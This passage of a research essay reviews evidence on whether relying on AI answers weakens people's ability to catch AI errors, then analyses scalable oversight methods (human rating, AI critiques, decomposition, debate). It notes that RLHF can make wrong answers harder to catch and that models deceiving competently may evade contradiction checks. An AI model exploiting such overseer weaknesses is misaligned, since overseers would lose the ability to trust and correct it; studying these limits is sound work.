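|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions. But people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers, so 97% of them stayed in the analysis, compared with 74% of the others. The people left in the group without the AI were therefore more capable on average. The second experiment tested people before anyone had the AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no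 longer was.

In all three experiments, the gap in skipped problems is about half as large as the gap in solved ones, so up to half of the lost performance could come from people not trying, and the rest from wrong answers. Either would be a problem in a reviewer, since one who gives up too early misses errors she could have found. But lost motivation may be easier to restore than lost knowledge. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on their answers.

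In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it:

| Reported use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

People who asked only for hints did as well as those who never had the AI (77%). More capable or more motivated people may have preferred hints, so this result does not show that hints are harmless. People who ignored the AI did much better than the group without access, although both had worked unaided, which suggests that the groups differed in ability or motivation. The groups did not differ significantly on the earlier test, but that test had only three easy questions and could have missed real differences in ability.

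People who took direct answers also scored 11 points lower than they had on the earlier test. That fits the definition of erosion, but adults probably don't forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. More likely, they had lost momentum or missed the practice that kept everyone else's scores up. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

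### Doctors who had used AI

The best-known evidence of skill erosion comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera. A main aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can help by highlighting suspicious areas on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterward.

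Both figures come from examinations without AI, so they compare the doctors' unaided ability. The detection rate fell by about a fifth. If AI caused that drop, it seriously eroded a skill the doctors already had.

But the study was observational, and Liu and colleagues count it among evidence that is "largely correlational". Different patients came in before and after the change, and a group with fewer adenomas would produce a lower detection rate even if the doctors were just as good. A heavier workload could also lower the rate. Doctors might also have used AI for the patients they were more worried about, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the rest. Clinics that never introduced AI would have been a useful comparison, because a similar fall there would point to some other cause.

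The detection rate is also an indirect measure of error, because it counts the patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, not the adenomas they missed. A stronger study would have doctors examine the same recorded colonoscopies before and after a period of AI use, with experts agreeing beforehand on where the adenomas are.

Even if the fall is real, it may not extend to knowledge. Spotting a small growth on a moving image depends on attention and trained perception. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to highlight growths might scan the screen less actively, much as people may have looked less carefully at news pictures after talking to a chatbot. They could develop that habit without forgetting anything about adenomas.

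### Which harm, and whether anyone searched

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for experts losing skills and "never-skilling" for novices not acquiring them. The studies differ in which of these they can detect, and most have little to do with search.

| Study | What people did without AI | Comparison | Harm suggested | Role of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | Judged new claims | Searchers and news readers | Forgone learning, if searching really helped | One group searched for itself |
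| Rani and colleagues | Spotted fake news items | The same people in earlier weeks | Erosion, possibly brief | The chatbot searched, not the user |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answered questions about code, including debugging | Programmers without AI | Forgone learning | Both groups could search the web |
| Liu and colleagues | Solved fractions and reading problems | People who never had AI | An immediate drop, partly in effort | None |
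| Budzyń and colleagues | Looked for adenomas | The same clinics before AI | Erosion, if AI was the cause | None |

There is stronger evidence that AI use keeps people from learning than that it erodes what they already know. Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random and watched recordings to make sure that nobody in the comparison group used AI. No one knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group's lower scores must reflect learning that did not happen, although the paper calls the loss "erosion". Both longer studies that suggest erosion lack a comparison group without AI.

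It is much less certain that a lack of searching causes the harm. Shen and Tamkin's AI users could search the web as freely as everyone else, but they seem to have missed the experience of fixing their own errors. Only Churina and colleagues compared AI answers and searching as ways of learning to detect errors, and the results for their search group are the hardest to trust.

Forgone learning may also affect people who are not novices. More than half of the programmers in the Trio study had been coding for at least seven years, though The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. Senior engineers keep meeting new tools and unfamiliar code, so they too can miss learning they would need to review that code.

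## Detecting errors in an AI answer while reading it

An overseer usually has an AI's work in front of her when she judges it, so how well she finds errors while reading it often matters more than what she could do alone. The two abilities can differ because an answer may contain clues to its own mistakes, such as an inconsistency or a link to a page that contradicts it. It may also be so clearly written that a reader accepts a statement she would have questioned from a stranger.

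### From suspicion to correction

The AI answer in the first section falsely claims that ibuprofen interferes mainly with calcium channel blockers. To catch the error, the pharmacy student has to suspect that something is wrong, decide to check, find evidence, and trust that evidence over the answer.

She can fail at any of these points. The sentence may sound like all the others, so she reads past it. She may have a vague doubt but not check it because she has a deadline. If she does check, she may land on a page about ibuprofen that never mentions calcium channel blockers. And if she finds a hospital page that contradicts the answer, she may assume that the AI drew on newer research.

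A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others. Links to sources make evidence easier to find, but they are little use to a reader who doesn't suspect an error. A warning label may make a reader suspect an error but still leave them with no way to check.

### When checking is worth the effort

A simple cost-benefit account treats the decision to check as a bet. Checking is worthwhile when

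chance of error × loss avoided × chance that checking finds the error > cost of checking

Suppose 10% of the answers the student gets are wrong, and each error she misses leads to 60 minutes of rework. A check takes 3 minutes and catches three in four errors. It saves her an expected 0.10 × 60 × 0.75 = 4.5 minutes, which is more than it takes, so she should check every answer. Then the company releases a model that is wrong only 4% of the time. The expected saving falls to 1.8 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so she should stop checking.

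| Per 100 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 4 |
| Answers she checks | 100 | 0 |
| Errors she catches | 7.5 | 0 |
| Errors she misses | 2.5 | 4 |
| Minutes lost to checking and rework | 450 | 240 |

She misses more errors with the better model, even though she behaved sensibly and saved three and a half hours. That is a good trade-off for a student doing her own coursework, but a worse one when someone else bears the loss. If a patient loses 600 minutes to each missed error, a check on the newer model is worth 18 minutes, but a reviewer who counts only the 60 minutes she loses herself will skip it.

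Fluent writing, by contrast, can lower the reader's estimate of the chance of error without changing the chance itself. If the older model wrote so well that the student guessed its error rate at 4%, she would stop checking and miss all ten errors. A reader who stops checking also stops finding the errors that would correct her estimate. Citations may have the same effect. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations raised people's trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or made up.

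Ma, Yue and Li (2026) argue in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* that learners tend to accept a fluent answer when they know little about the subject, have trouble recognizing errors, or see little benefit in checking.

### How often the answers are wrong

The chance of error depends heavily on what counts as an error. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches into Google in March and April 2026 and split the resulting AI summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve from those pages.

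These figures measure how faithfully the summaries follow their sources, not whether they are true. A summary may be correct where it contradicts an outdated page, or wrong because it accurately repeats a page's mistake. Some of the missing 7.0% may have been in parts of a page that the researchers' software could not read.

A low error rate per claim can mean a much higher error rate per answer. If a summary makes ten claims, and each has an independent 4.1% chance of contradicting its source, about a third of such summaries will contain at least one contradiction. The real share is probably lower, since errors are likely to cluster in the same summaries.

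Xu and colleagues also cite two audits of other systems with much worse results. In a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of statements. An audit of ChatGPT Search found that it confidently credited material to the wrong source in most cases tested. The first audit counts partial support as a failure, and a statement credited to the wrong source in the second can still be true. The systems and questions also differed, so these results can't be compared directly with those for Google's summaries.

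One finding was that the quality of the cited sources had little to do with whether the summary reported them faithfully. A student who sees a respected hospital among the citations and reads no further has checked the hospital's reputation, but not whether its page agrees with the answer.

### How often people open the links

Few Google users read beyond an AI summary. As mentioned in the first section, they click a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. This finding comes from Pew Research Center's browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025, which Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Participants clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with a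 summary (26% against 16%).

The number of source clicks may be somewhat higher than reported, because the researchers recorded at most three cited links per summary and collected the summaries in April, after the searches. The comparison with pages without summaries is also imperfect, since Google shows summaries more often for questions and longer queries. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for this, but an experiment can rule out such explanations more convincingly.

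*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 people in January and February 2026. For some of them, a browser extension removed Google's summaries for two weeks and closed the gap this left on the page. On searches that would have produced a summary, this group clicked on 0.61 unpaid results per search, while people who saw the summaries clicked on 0.38. Summaries therefore cause people to open fewer pages, with clicks falling by 38% in this experiment, a figure Agarwal (2026) later updated to 39.8%. People who lost the summaries found their searches about as easy and useful as everyone else did, so by their own account the extra clicks were not much of a burden.

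People open links more often in some settings, such as a newspaper's website, where visitors probably want to read articles anyway. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 37,561 people who searched The Washington Post's website in late 2024. When an AI answer appeared above the results, readers opened one of its cited articles after about 14% of searches. Clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, so each search led to less reading. But readers also searched more often, and overall they opened 6% more articles than readers without AI answers.

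Lee and colleagues point out that clicking on a source doesn't necessarily mean checking the answer against it. People also open sources for more detail, and those who don't may be satisfied or may have lost interest. Surveys can ask about motives, though people may exaggerate how careful they are. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents in 27 countries said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Most of that gap exists because only 9% use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% said they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette. The Decoder reports that 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts, a larger share than among users of search engines or social media.

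Some people check an answer by running a separate search, which would not show up as a click on a citation. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 226 US adults and found that chatbots and search engines led people to outside websites at similar rates. In sessions that included both tools, about 60% of the switches after which a person never went back were from search to chatbot, and 40% were from chatbot to search. A person who uses search to check a chatbot would appear in the 40%, along with everyone who moved to search for some other reason. People may therefore do a good deal of checking that doesn't appear in the link data, but the study doesn't show how much.

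### What people do when the answer is wrong

To find out whether people catch errors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 90 people five pairs of SUVs and asked them to pick the one in each pair with more cargo space relative to its length. Some people used ordinary web search, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model handled the first four pairs well. The last pair included the Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

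| | Web search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer about the last pair, and none of them noticed the error. All 27 chose the wrong vehicle, and none asked a further question after seeing the answer. The other 24 (47%) chose correctly because the model had given them correct answers. Most people who got a wrong answer to a single query had pasted in the task's question unchanged, while those who got a right one had tended to reword it. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate replies.

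In this experiment, people avoided errors by how they asked their questions, and nobody caught one by reading the answer. Ordinary search encourages people to break a question into parts, which gives some support to the idea that search skills protect them. But here those skills worked by preventing the error from appearing, which doesn't help a reviewer who has to judge an answer that already contains one.

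The participants also had little reason to check. They received $4 for finishing, there was no penalty for choosing the wrong SUV, and the tool had just been reliable four times in a row. On the cost-benefit account, most of them were right not to check. With a model that gets 4% of such questions wrong, people who accepted every answer would still choose correctly about 91% of the time, almost as often as the web searchers, and would take half as long. A shopper could reasonably accept that, but oversight exists to catch the remaining errors, and the AI users did so in 0 of 27 cases.

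In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make people more suspicious of AI answers. They gave 120 people a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that reports the probability it assigned to each word or number it produced. For some people, the tool marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less. Others also saw more probable measurements in green. On the pair that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% who saw only red and 58% who saw both colors.

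The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those who began the difficult task with a single complicated question, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up, compared with at most 2 of 19 without it, though that still left about half of the people with highlighting who did not check.

The experiment also made checking unusually easy. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. They also chose an error in which the model had low confidence. If a model makes a mistake with high confidence, this system will color the mistake green and may make people trust it more.

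*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2024) found similar overreliance in fact-checking. Eighty crowdworkers judged claims using either search results or an AI's explanation of why a claim was true or false. Those who read the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Having the AI argue both sides reduced this overreliance, though people still did not do significantly better than with search results. Showing them the explanation alongside the search results was no better than showing the search results alone.

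Both experiments used models that are now several years old. Current systems make fewer mistakes like the 4Runner one, so people today would encounter fewer errors on such tasks. But they wouldn't necessarily notice a larger share of those errors, and if the cost-benefit account is right, they would check answers even less.

### Checking with a search engine at hand

A more recent experiment looked at how people check claims when told to. Ma and colleagues gave 96 students at a Chinese vocational college a workplace problem about returns and after-sales rules in online shopping, and told them all to check important claims. The students used ChatGPT with the GPT-5.3 model, Bing search without AI answers, or both. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. They then solved a similar problem with the same tools.

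| | AI only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time spent on information about sources | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Score on the second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Students with only ChatGPT trusted their tool most and checked it least. But they could not open web pages, so they could seek a second source only by asking ChatGPT for one. Some of the gap in checking is therefore due to the tool's limits rather than the students' choices. The graders also gave marks for source quality, which probably put the ChatGPT group at a disadvantage on the second problem.

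The group with both tools gives a better idea of what students do when they can choose. They could have relied on ChatGPT alone, but 78% checked a claim against a second source, and the group finished two minutes sooner than the students with only a search engine. However, unlike people outside a laboratory, these students had 20 minutes set aside, had their eyes tracked and were told to verify. Ma and colleagues warn that students may not choose to check without being told to.

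Students who checked more also scored higher on the second problem, even when the comparison included only the two groups with web access. Checking may have improved their answers, or more capable students may check more. The scores measure the quality of the finished work and only indirectly the ability to detect mistakes, because the researchers did not plant errors and count how many each student caught.

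### What prior knowledge adds

Link (3) of the argument is that people who understand less notice fewer errors. None of the AI search experiments above measured what participants already knew about the subject, such as their knowledge of cars in the SUV study. Ma and colleagues did measure experience with AI tools and with web search, but that is different from knowledge of the subject. Neither kind of experience was related to scores on the second problem after they accounted for how students had checked.

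In theory, knowledge should help at every step. It helps a person notice that a wrong statement looks odd, choose a source that would settle the matter, search faster, and overrule the answer with confidence. Noticing may matter most, because it lets her check selectively. The newer model is wrong 4 times in 100. If the student now knows enough that half of the wrong answers seem odd to her, along with 5% of the right ones, then about 7 answers in 100 will seem odd, and 2 of those will be wrong. An odd-looking answer therefore has about a 29% chance of being wrong, which makes a 3-minute check worth 13 minutes. She checks those 7 answers and catches 1.5 errors on average. A beginner who finds every answer equally plausible checks none of them and catches no errors.

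Students seem to recognize this problem. Divekar and colleagues describe a "knowledge paradox" from their earlier research. Students said they lacked the expertise to verify what a chatbot told them, but could not gain that expertise from the chatbot unless they could verify its answers. In the nutrition diaries described earlier, people rarely mentioned checking a fact against their own knowledge, whichever tool they used. They may have known too little to do so, or such checks may happen too quickly to write down.

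The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on a standard scale, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 45%.

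More experienced radiologists were clearly more likely to resist wrong suggestions. The evidence was already on the screen, so the time needed to fetch it can't explain the errors. The radiologists who erred either didn't suspect the suggestion or didn't overrule it. But the three groups differed in more than knowledge. Senior doctors may be more used to disagreeing with a colleague or a machine, and people who were bad at the job may have left it. Reading X-rays, like spotting adenomas, also depends more on trained perception than checking a written answer does.

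The evidence for link (3) is moderate at best. There is good evidence that people often accept wrong AI answers, and some evidence that experts accept fewer of them than novices do. The evidence lacks an experiment that changes how much people know and then counts how many planted errors they catch while reading an AI's answer. Such an experiment could have half the participants learn a subject through search and the other half through an answer engine.

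The size of the effect is even less certain. The gap between 20% and 45% separates beginners from specialists with years of practice, so it is better evidence about forgone learning than about the erosion of existing knowledge. A person who learned somewhat less from a month of AI answers would presumably lose only a fraction of that difference. Preserving people's knowledge would also not be enough to make them reliable checkers, since even the most experienced radiologists erred in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

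## What oversight methods require the human to know

People don't reliably catch errors just by reading an AI's answer, so researchers in scalable oversight try to design methods that let a person judge correctly while knowing less than the AI. Whether a general loss of understanding would weaken a method depends on what kind of understanding it relies on.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose the pharmacy student gets a job checking AI answers about medicines. She may know facts about the domain, such as that ibuprofen makes ACE inhibitors less effective. She may be good at weighing arguments and sources, and notice when a study cited in an answer doesn't support the answer's conclusion. And she may know how AI systems fail, for example that a chatbot often sticks to a mistake for the rest of the conversation.

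No single person needs all of this knowledge. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish domain experts, who evaluate a system's outputs, from developers, who watch for technical failures. In their example of a hospital that uses AI to read head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer checks whether the system's performance is drifting.

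The main oversight methods use these kinds of knowledge in different proportions.

| Method | What the person sees | What she decides | What she most needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | A question and one or more AI answers | Which answer is better, or how good it is | Facts of the domain |
| AI-written critiques | An answer and a list of alleged flaws | Whether each flaw is real and serious | Enough facts to check a specific allegation |
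| Checkable parts | One small claim or step at a time | Whether that part is correct | Facts about that part, or how to look them up |
| Aided non-experts scored against experts | A question and an AI she can consult | Her own answer to the question | When to believe the AI |
| Debate | Two AI systems arguing for opposite answers | Which side is right | How to weigh arguments and evidence |

Most of the evidence comes from experiments. Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production.

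### Rating answers directly

Many AI developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. This training can make wrong answers harder for evaluators to catch, so mistakes in the ratings can have lasting effects.

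A simple calculation shows how a loss of knowledge would affect the ratings. A judge sees two answers, one of which contains a flaw. She spots the flaw with probability p and otherwise guesses, so she picks the right answer with probability

p + (1 − p)/2

If p, her chance of spotting the flaw, falls from 0.6 to 0.4, her accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Accuracy falls by half as much as p because she guesses when she misses the flaw, and half of her guesses are correct.

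The developer could also ask three judges and go with the majority. If each judge is right with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). That gives 90% for the better-informed judges and 78% for the less-informed ones. Nine less-informed judges would be needed to match three better-informed ones.

Extra judges help only if they miss different flaws. Suppose three judges all learned the subject from the same answer engine and spot the same flaws. They all guess on the remaining pairs, and a majority of three guesses is right half the time, so the group does no better than one judge. Judges who miss a flaw may not guess, though. If they all prefer the flawed answer because it is better written, their accuracy falls to p, or 40% for the less knowledgeable group.

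### Critiques written by an AI

Checking an alleged flaw is often easier than finding one. The student might not notice that a sentence about calcium channel blockers is false, but if an AI critic writes that the cited hospital page contradicts it, she can check the page. She still needs to know enough to tell whether the criticism is right.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using models much weaker than today's. They asked people to find faults in short summaries of longer texts. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. People who saw eight AI-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. The two groups took about the same time, and the writers of the misleading summaries judged a similar share of their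 criticisms valid (71% and 73%).

These people did not need outside facts, because they had the full text. The researchers had told them to read only as much as they needed, so the critiques probably helped by directing their attention. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that critiques make up for missing knowledge.

Missing knowledge played a larger part in a later experiment on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. AI critics caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that the reviewers made fewer comments. They rank gaps in the reviewers' knowledge second, for instance of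 a particular Python library, and the difficulty of the bugs third.

The AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from an AI critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and included fewer invented problems than the AI did by itself. They often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own. This suggests their knowledge was most useful for rejecting false criticisms.

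In the same research, McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating to only 6%. Part of the difference arises because the critic picked out suspicious answers. Still, two raters may agree that an answer is flawless because both have missed the same problem.

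Whether critiques protect oversight from a loss of knowledge depends on what a judge needs to know to recognize a valid one. Suppose a critic helps a judge notice half of the flaws she would otherwise miss. If she spots 60% of flaws unaided, she now notices 80% and is right about 90% of pairs. If she spots only 40% unaided, she notices 70% and is right about 85%. The critic halves the accuracy she loses by knowing less. But a judge who knows less may also find it harder to tell good criticisms from bad ones. If the critic helps the judge who spots 40% unaided notice only a quarter of the flaws she would otherwise miss, her accuracy is 78% instead of 85%.

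| Arrangement | Accuracy if a judge spots 60% of flaws unaided | Accuracy if she spots 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 70% |
| Three independent judges | 90% | 78% |
| Three judges who miss the same flaws | 80% | 70% |
| One judge with a critic who is equally helpful at both levels | 90% | 85% |
| One judge with a critic who is half as helpful to her when she knows less | 90% | 78% |

In the last case, the loss of knowledge lowers accuracy more than it would without a critic (by 12.5 points instead of 10). The figures leave out false criticisms, which could lower accuracy further.

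### Breaking a task into parts

A person who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge each of its claims. The pharmacy student could check separately what an ACE inhibitor is, what ibuprofen does to the kidneys, and whether the cited trial included people with high blood pressure. Each check needs only a few facts, and she can look those up.

Someone also has to check that the parts cover everything important. An answer can contain only true statements and still leave out that taking ibuprofen with both an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic can damage the kidneys. A person who checks the statements one by one will not notice the omission unless she knows enough to expect the warning.

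*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test with people. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and knew that such answers were usually but not always correct. The freelancers then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that could help them check its answer.

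One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed by one word, so one suggestion on the list was to look up the exact meanings of "klaku" and "krixa". Someone who knew no Lojban could do that with a dictionary.

The lists did not help overall. People who had them answered 73% of questions correctly, and people without them answered 74% correctly. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The quality of the lists may partly explain this, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

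The order may also have mattered, because people saw the AI's answer before they did their research. Afterward they were more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any evidence for one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. Even participants who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer became more confident in wrong ones.

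Ten other people answered the same questions using web search alone. They averaged 73%, about the same as the other groups, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two got 50% and 58%.

Ten people are too few to show that good searchers do better without AI. But the narrower spread among the other 106 is what one would expect if GPT-4's answers had led many of them to the same right and wrong conclusions. If so, a vote among them would correct few mistakes, even though they researched separately.

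### Scoring aided non-experts against experts

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested the sandwiching design from the first section on difficult multiple-choice questions. People who answered while talking to a language model did better than people alone or the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and proposed a less encouraging explanation, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have led to better answers. Harder questions could also have produced this pattern, because people would discuss them for longer and still get more of them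 wrong.

The explanation matters because that strategy depends on domain facts. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, independently of whether the model gets them right. If she accepts the model's answers to the rest, she scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%. Her advantage over the model is the share of questions she knows multiplied by the model's error rate, here 5 points. If she knew 10% of the answers, it would be 2.5 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, her advantage would be 1 point if she knew 20% and half a point if she knew 10%. So as models improve, knowing fewer facts lowers a person's score by less, but mainly because those facts were adding less to begin with.

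Recchia and colleagues ran their own version of Bowman and colleagues' experiment, using questions that most people could not answer from memory. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, three of which the model got right. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterward, slightly but significantly below the model's 75%. When participants knew few of the relevant facts, the advantage over the model alone that Bowman and colleagues had found disappeared.

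Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They improved no more than the others overall, but they were more accurate on questions that the model got wrong. The second result is more useful for oversight, because a person who always agreed with the model could score 75% on this test without catching any errors.

### Knowing how AI systems fail

Some people in that experiment did catch errors in subjects they knew little about. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a person answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both.

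The instructions helped them with this by explaining that the model tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes, and that resetting the conversation and asking again could reveal contradictions. This is knowledge about AI systems, so it works as well for surgery as for Lojban, but it may go out of date quickly. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

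Using AI often doesn't necessarily teach people how it fails. The people in the SUV experiment who accepted a wrong answer finished the task with no more reason to distrust the AI than they had at the start.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which is right. The judge doesn't need to know the subject, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

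In the original proposal for debate, the debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge has to settle only one small part of it, so it is also a way of breaking up a task. Most experiments with people have used a simpler version, in which the judge reads the whole exchange.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with judges who had none of the relevant facts, because the questions were about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story and show the judge short quotations that software confirmed as genuine. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of cases when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

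*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but had AI models do the debating.

| What the judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question and two possible answers | 60% |
| A single AI adviser, wrong half of the time | 78% |
| A debate between two AI models | 88% |
| The story itself (readers in an earlier study) | At least 89% |

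This table is the best evidence that debate can make up for missing facts. People who judged the answers directly without reading the story scored about 29 points lower than people who had read it. With a debate, they scored almost as well as the readers. The comparison is imperfect because the readers were different people, and Khan and colleagues expect that readers would have scored above 89% on the questions in their experiment.

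Both experiments are several years old, and the models have changed a great deal since. The experiments also made judging easier than it would be in most real subjects, because the judges could trust the quotations and the story contained everything relevant. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without trustworthy quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true. In a debate about ibuprofen, both sides could quote real studies, and the judge would have to decide which to believe.

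Debate therefore requires judges to know fewer facts, but they must be able to weigh evidence well. Michael and colleagues found that judges varied in this skill. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. When judges got a debate wrong, the researchers often found more than one reason. In 38% of these debates, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which even a skilled judge could not fully make up for.

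Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. This selection was a reasonable way to test what debate can achieve, but less careful judges would probably have scored lower.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, which found a much smaller benefit. The 507 participants, recruited online, answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the topic. In the basic version, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, in which each copy took three short turns.

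Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant increase. Among people who instead talked to a single AI adviser, which the researchers used as a stand-in for training on human ratings, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the published percentages imply that only about 92 people were in the debate condition and 80 in the other, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. So could the difference between 57.6% and the 50% expected from guessing.

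These judges may have done so much worse than those in the earlier experiments because they had no training, read short arguments, and saw no software-verified quotations. Another possible reason is that many started with a false belief, whereas nearly all of the judges in Michael and colleagues' study began undecided. A student who has accepted an answer engine's wrong answer about a drug likewise comes to a debate with a false belief, while one who has never looked up the drug comes undecided. Forgone learning may therefore do less harm to debate than overreliance does.

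Asking several people did not help much either. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes after the debates, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges. If three such judges made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. Counting confident votes more heavily raised the groups' score to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate made no difference. The simple vote may have fallen short of 67% because judges tend to make the same mistakes, but with only about 72 groups, the gap could also be due to chance.

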